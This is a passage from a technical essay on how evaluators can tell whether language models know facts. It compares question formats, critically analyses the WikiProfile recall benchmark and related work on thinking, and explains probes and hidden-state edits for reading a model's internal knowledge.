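Even success in every format can mislead an evaluator, since a model could answer b8c6 in all four versions of the first chess example because it remembers the opening. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a model that does addition by looking up memorised sums in a table. They wouldn't call it competent at addition, because it couldn't handle a sum outside the table. If the table included sums written in words as well as digits, switching between those formats wouldn't reveal the memorisation, but testing sums outside the table would. Memorisation matters less when the evaluator is testing a single fact, such as who wrote a novel, because the test is only of memory.

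A model's success in one format can show why it failed in another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model, one that has only learned to continue text, taking a false-belief test. The model must predict what a person with outdated information will think or do. It may be unable to answer in the required form but still give the right ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one. That would suggest that the answer form caused the failure, unless the right ending is just the more common phrase. The evaluator can check by comparing the same two endings after a story in which the person's information is up to date. The model should now give the other ending the higher probability.

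If a model succeeds only with listed options, the evaluator needs to know how much the options helped. A model that picks good chess moves from a list, and does much better than a program that sees only the list, has some judgement that did not show in the test without a list. The inference is less clear when the options add information, as in the test where GPT-4o could almost never recall who wrote rarely cited papers but usually picked the right list of names.

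Failure in every format is the hardest result to interpret, because the formats may all share one obstacle. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and similar early models, which fill in a missing word. They wrote an average of nearly nine wordings for each kind of fact. The best model, BERT-large, got 65.7% of the facts right with at least one wording. They took the failures as evidence that the models had not stored much of the knowledge. That is reasonable, but every wording was a short sentence with a blank, so the test could have missed facts that the models would have recalled with a longer passage.

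### When a success outweighs a failure

How much a result should change the evaluator's mind depends on how often a model would produce it with the knowledge and how often without. If $K$ means that the model knows a fact and $R$ is the result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(K\mid R)}{P(\text{not }K\mid R)}=\frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not }K)}\times\frac{P(R\mid K)}{P(R\mid \text{not }K)}$$

The next table uses invented pass rates and starts from even odds that the model knows the fact:

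| Format | Passes if it knows | Passes if it doesn't | Chance it knows, after a pass | Chance it knows, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 70% | 1% | 99% | 23% |
| Four options | 95% | 25% | 79% | 6% |
| Four options, two easy to reject | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |

A model is unlikely to produce a specific name by chance, so a correct answer to the open question is almost conclusive evidence that it knows the name. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model that knows the name may still misread the question or fail to retrieve the answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, point out that psychologists face the same problem with children, who sometimes fail a task because they didn't understand the experimenter's question.

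When a question comes with answer options, failure becomes more informative than success, because a model that knows the answer should nearly always recognise it, while one that doesn't will often pass anyway. If a model passes with four options and fails the open question, the two results almost cancel out, and the chance that it knows the fact rises only from 50% to 54%. This assumes that the two results are independent given whether the model knows the fact.

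The same reasoning applies to any format that gives away the answer. A list of chess moves that marks one as checkmate raises the pass rate of a model that can't read the board, so a pass is weaker evidence that a model can read it. The evaluator can estimate that rate by testing a system that can't have the knowledge, such as a program that never sees the board, or by asking about events that happened after the model's training ended.

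### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, designed their benchmark, WikiProfile, to measure storage and recall of the same facts. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the original bassist of the Scottish band Love and Money:

- The completion task gives the start of the Wikipedia article and stops just before his name.
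- The contextual question gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name.
- Two direct questions ask for his name without the passage, one in words close to the article's and one in everyday language.
- Two reverse questions, also in two wordings, ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of another group.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with options.

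A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on either of the first two tasks, and as knowing it if it succeeds on all four direct and reverse questions without options. The researchers tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to every question, more than four million in all.

They then sorted the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for six of the models:

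| Model | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled | Not encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
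| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 26% of the facts but could not recall them directly, and the figure for GPT-5 was 34% (the paper's introduction gives 25 to 33%). Thinking reduced these figures to 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models now make factual errors mainly because they can't retrieve facts they have encoded.

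They also argue that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving recall, citing the Gemma 3 family, where recall failures made up a growing share of errors as the models grew. But a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded, and the larger models had encoded far more. Among encoded facts, direct recall in this family rose with model size, from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion.

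Errors in the questions or the grading probably explain little of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, and a GPT-5 grader agreed with its grades on 98.2% of 4,160 sampled answers. People also reviewed every fact for which four strong models all failed one of the questions, and removed 43 facts with faulty questions. The main results held when the researchers required almost all answers, rather than just a majority, to be right.

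### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

The two definitions would produce a gap even if a model found all the tasks equally easy, because it can encode a fact with one success out of two but needs four out of four to know it. Suppose a model passes every task with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{encodes})=1-(1-0.9)^2=0.99,\qquad P(\text{knows})=0.9^4\approx 0.66$$

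These percentages are similar to those of the strongest models, although this imaginary model is just as good at ordinary questions as at the encoding tasks.

Real passes aren't independent over the whole set of facts. Gemma 3 27B encoded 76.4% of them. If it had passed every task independently and at the same rate, it would have needed a rate of about 51% to encode that many, and it would have known only 7% of the facts. It knew 36.8%. It must have tended to pass or fail tasks about the same fact together, as one would expect if it had stored some facts and not others.

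However, the gap in recall concerns only the facts that a model has encoded, and the objection is stronger for these facts. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. If the two directions were independent, it would have passed all four questions for 61%. It actually passed all four for about 65%, so failing in one direction was only weakly related to failing in the other.

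These figures imply that GPT-5 failed at least one question in each direction for only about 8% of the facts it had encoded. For another 28%, it passed both questions in one direction but not in the other. If reliable answers in either direction were enough to count as knowledge, GPT-5 would know about 92% of its encoded facts instead of 65%. The paper's error analysis is consistent with this. In the larger models, failures in both directions made up only 15 to 30% of the facts that a model encoded but didn't know.

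A gap remains after allowing for the definitions. Each figure for GPT-5 combines two wordings, but if the wordings are equally hard, it limits the possible pass rate for a single question. On that assumption, GPT-5 passed a single direct question for between 83% and 91% of its encoded facts, and a single reverse question for between 74% and 87%. It therefore failed one direct question for at least 9% of the facts that it could produce with the passage in view. This supports the claim that recall fails, but on a much smaller scale than the headline figure of 34%. Comparing the pass rates for the contextual question and one direct question would show the effect of the passage most clearly.

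### Could the passage give away the answer?

The passages in the encoding tasks have a median length of 100 words, and some might let a model infer an answer it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this. For example, their instructions ruled out asking for an airline's country after stating that it is based in Johannesburg, because a reader who had never heard of the airline could still answer "South Africa". Their checks kept only 36% of the candidate answers. With thinking off, a model also had little opportunity to reason from clues.

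Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages don't reveal the answer to every model that reads them. A stronger model could still infer more from the clues in a passage, since it might know that a particular musician often played with the people mentioned there.

To estimate how often a model completes a passage correctly without having stored the fact, an evaluator could test it on passages about events after its training ended, or about invented people and bands. If the model completed 10% of these correctly, about 10% of the facts it hadn't stored would probably be counted as encoded. A higher score with the passage isn't a fault in itself, because the passage is also supposed to help the model retrieve facts it has stored.

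### Rare facts

Models make more errors about obscure subjects, and researchers have usually blamed limited storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. The first two rows of this table are their results for Gemini 3 Pro. The others show what the pass rate for each task would be if the passes were independent:

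| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Recalled directly, among encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 |
| Each encoding task, if independent | 93% | 77% | 16 |
| Each question, if independent | 96% | 89% | 7 |

The researchers conclude from the first two rows that Gemini 3 Pro stores rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but has far more trouble recalling them. The last two rows show how much this conclusion depends on the scoring. Accepting success on either task hides many encoding failures, while requiring success on all four questions multiplies the recall failures. If the outcomes were independent, rarity would affect the encoding tasks more.

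The real passes are correlated, so the true values lie between those in the two pairs of rows. Rare facts are clearly harder to recall, but it is less certain that the storage gap is small and the recall gap large. Reporting each task's pass rate in both groups would settle this.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B, which they called the reversal curse. According to Calderon and colleagues, later studies attributed it to the training objective (predicting each token from the ones before it), the way training proceeds, or an imbalance in the data.

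WikiProfile shows the same tendency in newer models. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer encoded facts when the question was reversed. The encoding tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions, but this doesn't explain the difference, which remained when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

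With multiple-choice options, the disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall one of them.

A model could pass the multiple-choice version even if it has learned an association in only one direction. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the options are Oasis and three other bands. A model that can recall the venue when given the band, but not the band when given the venue, could still answer by recalling where each of the four bands first played and picking the one that matches.

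The benchmark already contains the data needed to test the researchers' explanation. For each fact, an evaluator can check whether a model that recognises the right answer to the reverse question also answers the direct question unaided. If recognition is little better than guessing for facts the model cannot recall directly, models probably rely on the forward association. If it stays high for those facts, the researchers' explanation becomes more likely.

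Reverse questions also start from different information than direct ones and have different answers. One film in the benchmark premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but many films could have premiered there, so the reverse question also has to name the director. The direct and reverse questions test the same fact, but they aren't two presentations of the same question, unlike a FEN line and a complete grid.

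### A null result on phrasing

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 tests comparing questions that kept Wikipedia's wording with the conversational versions, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The tests covered four pairs of wordings for each of the 13 models, with and without thinking.

This result concerns overall pass rates, which can be equal even when the wording matters for many individual facts. The tests may also have missed moderate differences. If they treated the two sets of answers as separate samples, then with 2,150 facts and a pass rate near 80%, one wording would have to beat the other by nearly five percentage points for that difference alone to be significant under the strict correction.

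Still, the result shows that rewording doesn't always change scores as much as it did in some earlier experiments. Both versions required the same kind of short answer, and the grader accepted different phrasings. Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring can account for much of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording.

### Recall with thinking

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from nine points to two. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. None of these questions should need several steps of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking would help.

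Thinking made most of the Gemini and GPT-5 models more likely to get nearly all eight answers right, not just at least one. If thinking only made the answers more varied, at least one would be right more often, but the models would not be right more consistently. The three larger Gemma models had no special training in thinking. When the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, they became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently.

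A model might also infer the answer from other facts. If it remembers that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that booked new bands, it could make a good guess. Inference should sometimes work even for facts that the model has not encoded. But in models trained to think, thinking recovered less than 20% of those facts, compared with 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. This suggests that thinking mostly helps retrieval. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

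In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of extra computation from the effect of the thoughts themselves. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, the model's accuracy on one set of 1,000 factual questions was 26.2%, up from 20.6% without reasoning. On another set it was 55.4%, up from 45.7%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode can't explain the whole gain. Lengthening the filler eventually lowered accuracy.

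The repeated sentence contains no facts to reason from, so some of the failures when a model answers without thinking must come from too little processing before the answer. An evaluator who allows only an immediate answer is testing both whether the model has stored a fact and how quickly it can retrieve it.

Filler never helped as much as real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues also listed the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Recalling related facts seems to help the model find the right one, but wrong facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

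Their main measure was the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers is right. It can reveal facts that a model rarely produces, but a single success among so many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. A model with a 2% chance of guessing a year correctly has an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 independent guesses. The results on single answers avoid this problem.

A model may also know a fact that it fails to recall with thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. It concludes that reasoning models don't reason in the best way for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do it better. Other instructions or training might therefore help models recall some of the 11 to 12% of facts that they still failed to recall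 in WikiProfile.

### What counts as knowing

Researchers disagree about whether a model that answers correctly in one format but not in another knows the answer. One view is that knowledge requires stable answers. Elazar and colleagues define a consistent model as one that doesn't contradict itself when the wording changes, and Calderon and colleagues cite this work in support of their own definition of knowing. In the BERT experiments, BERT-large gave the correct answer for 48.1% of the facts with a standard wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with every wording.

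One argument for the strict rule is that users can't tell which wording will work. When asked in one wording where the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw was born, BERT-large correctly answered "Amsterdam". With two other wordings it answered "Madagascar" and "Luxembourg". Someone who saw only the first answer would trust the model too much. But consistency alone isn't enough, since a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was perfectly consistent and right only 23% of the time.

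On the other view, passing one fair test can be enough to show knowledge, because other formats may add demands unrelated to that knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They name three things that can hide it: extra task demands, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process inside the model. They also think a success can be challenged, so they don't treat every correct answer as proof of competence.

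Hu and Frank tested this idea on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared having a model write an answer with having it choose between given answers. They also compared asking a model a question about language with directly comparing the probabilities it assigns to words or sentences. In both cases the second method is less demanding. The less demanding methods generally gave higher scores, and the advantage was usually larger for smaller models. Hu and Frank conclude that demanding tests underestimate weaker models more than stronger ones.

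Guessing could produce the same pattern when a model chooses between given answers. Suppose a model can solve a share $s$ of the problems and picks at random between two options on the rest. It will score $s$ when it has to write the answer and $(1+s)/2$ when it chooses. Hu and Frank measure the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. In these units, the gap in this example is

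$$\ln\frac{1+s}{s}$$

which is 3.0 if the model can solve 5% of the problems, 1.1 if it can solve half and 0.7 if it can solve 90%. The gap shrinks as the model improves, although the written test has hidden nothing.

Their results on trick problems show that this can happen in practice. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The obvious answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Small models slightly preferred the right answer, while larger models strongly preferred the obvious one. But when the small models wrote their own answers, they tended to give neither, so their success at choosing is poor evidence that they could solve the problem.

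The grammar experiment supports Hu and Frank's argument better. They either asked the models which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked whether the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50% with both methods, so it can't explain why comparing probabilities generally gave better results. A model that prefers "Rachelle had bought that chair" to "Rachelle had bought that chairs" has learned something about English, even if it can't answer a question about the two sentences.

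Hu and Frank note that West and colleagues found models did better when they wrote answers than when they chose them, and suggest that unusually difficult wrong options may be the reason. An evaluator therefore can't assume which format makes fewer demands unrelated to the knowledge being tested.

The disagreement is often about whether a difficulty is part of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles where a model sees how one group of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was in a new order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool.

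Such a reply needs its own evidence, because an evaluator could blame almost any failure on some extra demand. One test could ask the model only which letter comes two places after another in the new alphabet. Another could repeat the puzzles with the position of every letter supplied. If the model fails the counting test but solves the puzzles when given the positions, counting was probably the obstacle. If it counts well and still fails the puzzles, the reply is much weaker.

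The same allowances should apply to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses whether it is fair to ignore people's mistakes when judging their grasp of syntax but count a model's mistakes against it. The alternative is to count mistakes by both and test them under similar conditions. Either way, a model doesn't need a perfect score to be credited with an ability that people exercise imperfectly.

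Reverse questions show how a result can depend on the definition of knowledge. Someone may be able to give a friend's telephone number yet fail to recognise it on a bill. Most people would still say that they know the number. By that standard, requiring a model to answer in both directions is too strict. But a model that helps people identify unknown numbers has to name the owner when given the number, and being able to recite the number when given the name doesn't help with that.

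Training offers some evidence that a model can store a fact even when its answer changes with the wording. Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller BERT model to give the same answer to different wordings, using only three kinds of fact, and tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right with every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The training contained none of the tested kinds of fact, so the model must already have stored much of what it now answered reliably. Training on the same sentences without rewarding consistency produced over half of the gain, which suggests that part of the original problem was the unfamiliar kind of sentence.

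## Checking the inference inside the model

Suppose a model chooses good moves from a board diagram but poor ones from FEN. Its answers can't show whether it failed to work out the position from the FEN line or worked it out but didn't use it. If the model's parameters are public, an evaluator can also examine its intermediate calculations. These may show whether the model represents the position under both formats, whether it does so in the same way, and whether its choice of move depends on that representation.

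A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states. To find out whether a model has worked out from a FEN line what stands on f3, an evaluator would do the following:

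1. Collect a few thousand positions and note what stands on f3 in each.
2. Run the model on each FEN line and save the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the prompt.
3. Train the probe on most of the positions to predict the piece from the saved numbers, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the probe on the remaining positions.
5. Repeat this for other layers, and choose the best layer on a separate set of positions.

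For a yes-or-no property, such as whether f3 holds a white knight, the simplest probe is linear. From a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ define a direction among the hidden states and $b$ sets the threshold between "no" and "yes". Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

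A probe's main weakness is that it may learn the task itself. The FEN line determines what stands on f3, so a powerful probe could learn to decode FEN from hidden states that merely record the characters. We would then learn little about the model from the probe's success.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

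| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags almost equally well, so their accuracy on those tags alone would not have shown how easily the second one could memorise. In a chess test, the evaluator could randomly assign a fixed label to each FEN group for the third rank, so that "5N2" is always labelled "rook". A probe that learns these labels as easily as the real contents of f3 is too powerful for the test.

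Selectivity is still a common check, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as a baseline for probes. But it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the words from the hidden states, which may differ between FEN and a grid. An evaluator comparing formats should report task accuracy and control accuracy for each format, along with selectivity.

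A control can also target a particular shortcut. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in one format and 40% in another, and a probe is used to predict which answers are correct. With equal numbers of questions in each format, a probe that detected only the format would reach an AUC of 0.71. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, where success depends on how far along a chain of reasoning a hidden state comes. Its control shuffles the labels only among states at the same point in the chain. The equivalent control here would shuffle the labels within each format, so a probe trained on them could still learn each format's success rate but nothing about individual questions.

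### Training on one format and testing on another

To find out whether a model represents the same information in the same way under two formats, the evaluator can train a probe on each and test both probes on both. These invented AUCs show one possible result:

| | Tested on FEN | Tested on grids |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on FEN | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Trained on grids | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Each probe works well on its own format but not on the other. The information is therefore readable in both formats, but the model probably represents it differently in each. If the FEN probe had reached only 0.60 on FEN too, the more likely explanation would be that the model hadn't computed the position, or had represented it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

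A probe can seem to fail on the second format only because the format shifts all the hidden states by about the same amount. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe trained to separate true from false statements in plain text. It separated them nearly as well in a chat format, but its scores were offset. With the threshold chosen on plain text, such a probe might classify almost every chat statement as true. The evaluator should therefore compare AUCs or set a new threshold for each format.

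In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue that testing a probe on a format it wasn't trained on does not show how generally the model can use its knowledge, because the probe may have learned a feature specific to its training examples. They therefore trained a new probe for each altered version of their statements and tested it on that version. The alterations included typing errors, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish.

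On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model, and the other models and datasets showed the same trend. A method based on the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" declined faster than the probes. The decline also occurred on questions the model had answered correctly in a benchmark test, so it wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know.

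Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. Some of the decline may have come from the software-generated alterations, because a typing error in a name or a bad translation can change whether a statement is true. If this made 10% of the labels wrong, even a reader who judged every statement perfectly would have an AUC of only about 0.9. Asking people to judge a sample of the altered statements would show how much accuracy was still possible.

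### Internal and external knowledge

A probe can also show whether a model holds an answer that it doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a measure, $K$, that applies equally to a model's outputs and its hidden states. For each question they collected many possible answers, scored every answer, and computed

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

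They used three external scores, which depend only on the model's output probabilities. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. For the third, they gave the model the question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that it would label the answer correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and the answer.

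One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B's scores were:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Judged correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
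| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and only the probe put all eight in the right order. It gave "Volvo" a score of just 0.080, but $K$ depends only on the order.

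The full experiment covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model, had another model grade them, and added the correct reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one the model had produced.

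For every model and every kind of question, the probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score. The relative gap averaged 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and 40% over the three models. For example, a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.57 would be a gap of 14%. Judging proposed answers was always the best external method. This explains Llama's small gap, since the probe's lead over the other two external methods was considerably larger.

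In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. When the correct answer was added, the probe sometimes ranked it above all the wrong ones. This happened in 9% of all questions according to the paper's introduction, and in 7.2% according to a later count that also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%. If each question in that 56% had 20 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct answer first in about 2.7% of all questions.

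Another reason for caution about these cases is that the added answer was the only candidate that came from a database instead of the model. The probe might have favoured it because it was a complete, well-formed name. Adding wrong names from the same database, such as other books' authors, would test this.

The probe was of limited practical use. Picking the answer it ranked highest among the model's 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the list had also included the correct answer whenever the model hadn't produced it, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

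The definition of $K$ averages over different wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one wording per question, so it shows a gap between hidden states and outputs but not how format affects that gap. An evaluator could compute internal and external $K$ separately for each format. If external $K$ fell in one format while internal $K$ stayed the same, the format probably made the answer harder to express. If both fell, the model may not have retrieved the answer at all.

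### A trained probe against an untrained prompt

The comparison in *Inside-Out* gives the probe an advantage. The probe learned from 4,000 labelled answers and used the best layer, while in the output method the model judged proposed answers without any examples. Training may explain some of the gap. A fairer comparison would let the output method learn from the same labelled answers, for instance through worked examples in the prompt.

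Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how much a small correction to the outputs can achieve. They gave models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

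The model's scores for the words "YES" and "NO" were more informative than its answers. "YES" always scored higher, but its lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a lead above a certain size before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers set this threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others. The table compares the results for three sizes of model:

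| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the lead of "YES" over "NO" | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the output scores was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.008 for the largest. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore available without looking inside the model. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

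The same mechanism can produce a format effect. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average lead moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking of the conclusions changed much less. Two prompts can therefore give very different accuracies even when the model separates valid from invalid conclusions almost equally well under both. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can check for this by computing the AUC and fitting a threshold for each format.

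A bad threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores. The choice of answer labels might explain some of it. Gekhman and colleagues had the models judge an answer by choosing A for correct or B for incorrect. In the logic test, the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options when B meant that the conclusion followed and A meant that it didn't. The model still separated the two kinds of conclusion, but it had the letters almost perfectly reversed. A for "correct" may be a more natural pairing, but repeating the *Inside-Out* test with "yes" and "no" would show how much the letters mattered.

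Probes need simple baselines too. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the smallest model still had an AUC of 0.817, which means that much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is much better evidence that the model had used the premises. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states, or better.

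A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may also be detecting which questions are easy. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's. On factual questions, the other model's states predicted correctness equally well for two of the three models. The model's own states predicted better only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and the advantage was modest. Gekhman and colleagues avoid much of this problem by ranking different answers to the same question.

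### Changing the hidden state

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether an answer depends on that information, researchers change the hidden state partway through the calculation, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the answer changes.

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, found that a probe could identify information in a model's internal state many layers before edits to that information had a detectable effect. They asked Qwen2.5 3B which continent a country is in. For each of 24 pairs of countries, they found a direction in the model's state that identified which of the two the question named. It gave the right country for every test question at all 36 layers. They then changed the state along that direction to see whether this reduced the model's preference for the right continent. The reduction was clearly larger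 than the one from random changes of the same size only from layer 28 on.

Their most relevant experiment changes the form of the answer. The prompt names two countries, such as Kenya and China, and asks for the continent of one. The model must reply with a noun (Africa), an adjective (African) or a made-up code (dax). In the last case, the prompt says which code stands for which continent but not where the countries are. The experiment worked as follows:

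1. For questions with noun answers, average the hidden states for each continent at one layer.
2. Subtract the average for Africa from the average for Asia, keeping only the differences between continents.
3. Add the result to the hidden state for a question about Kenya that requires an adjective or a code.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from the African answer to the Asian one, and compare this with eight random changes of the same size.

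The change fitted on nouns shifted the adjective answers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but it rarely worked for codes. The researchers tried six sets of codes per model and kept only those where the model answered every question correctly before the change. It passed their test in one of the five remaining sets for Qwen, none of the four for Llama and neither of the two for Gemma.

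The models had given the right codes, so they must have known the continents in that format too. The failure shows only that the fitted change doesn't act as an "Asia instead of Africa" instruction for every answer format.

The success with adjectives is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it looks, because the edits were made in such late layers. Llama was edited at layer 28 of 28, after which the model only converts the hidden state into scores for the next token. "Asia" and "Asian" probably get similar scores because the words are similar, so an edit that favours one may favour the other even if the model has no shared representation for the two formats. Editing an earlier layer would be a better test, and Llama has earlier layers to try, since removing the continent information affected its noun answers from layer 14 on.

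The facts also cover a narrow range. The noun averages came from six questions about three continents, and each of the two test groups had six more. Models know these facts well, but an evaluator mostly wants to explain failures. The sets of codes that the researchers excluded (one for Qwen, two for Llama and four for Gemma) might be more useful for this. If the right continent were readable inside the model and affected the answer in those cases, the model would have retrieved the fact but failed to turn it into a code.

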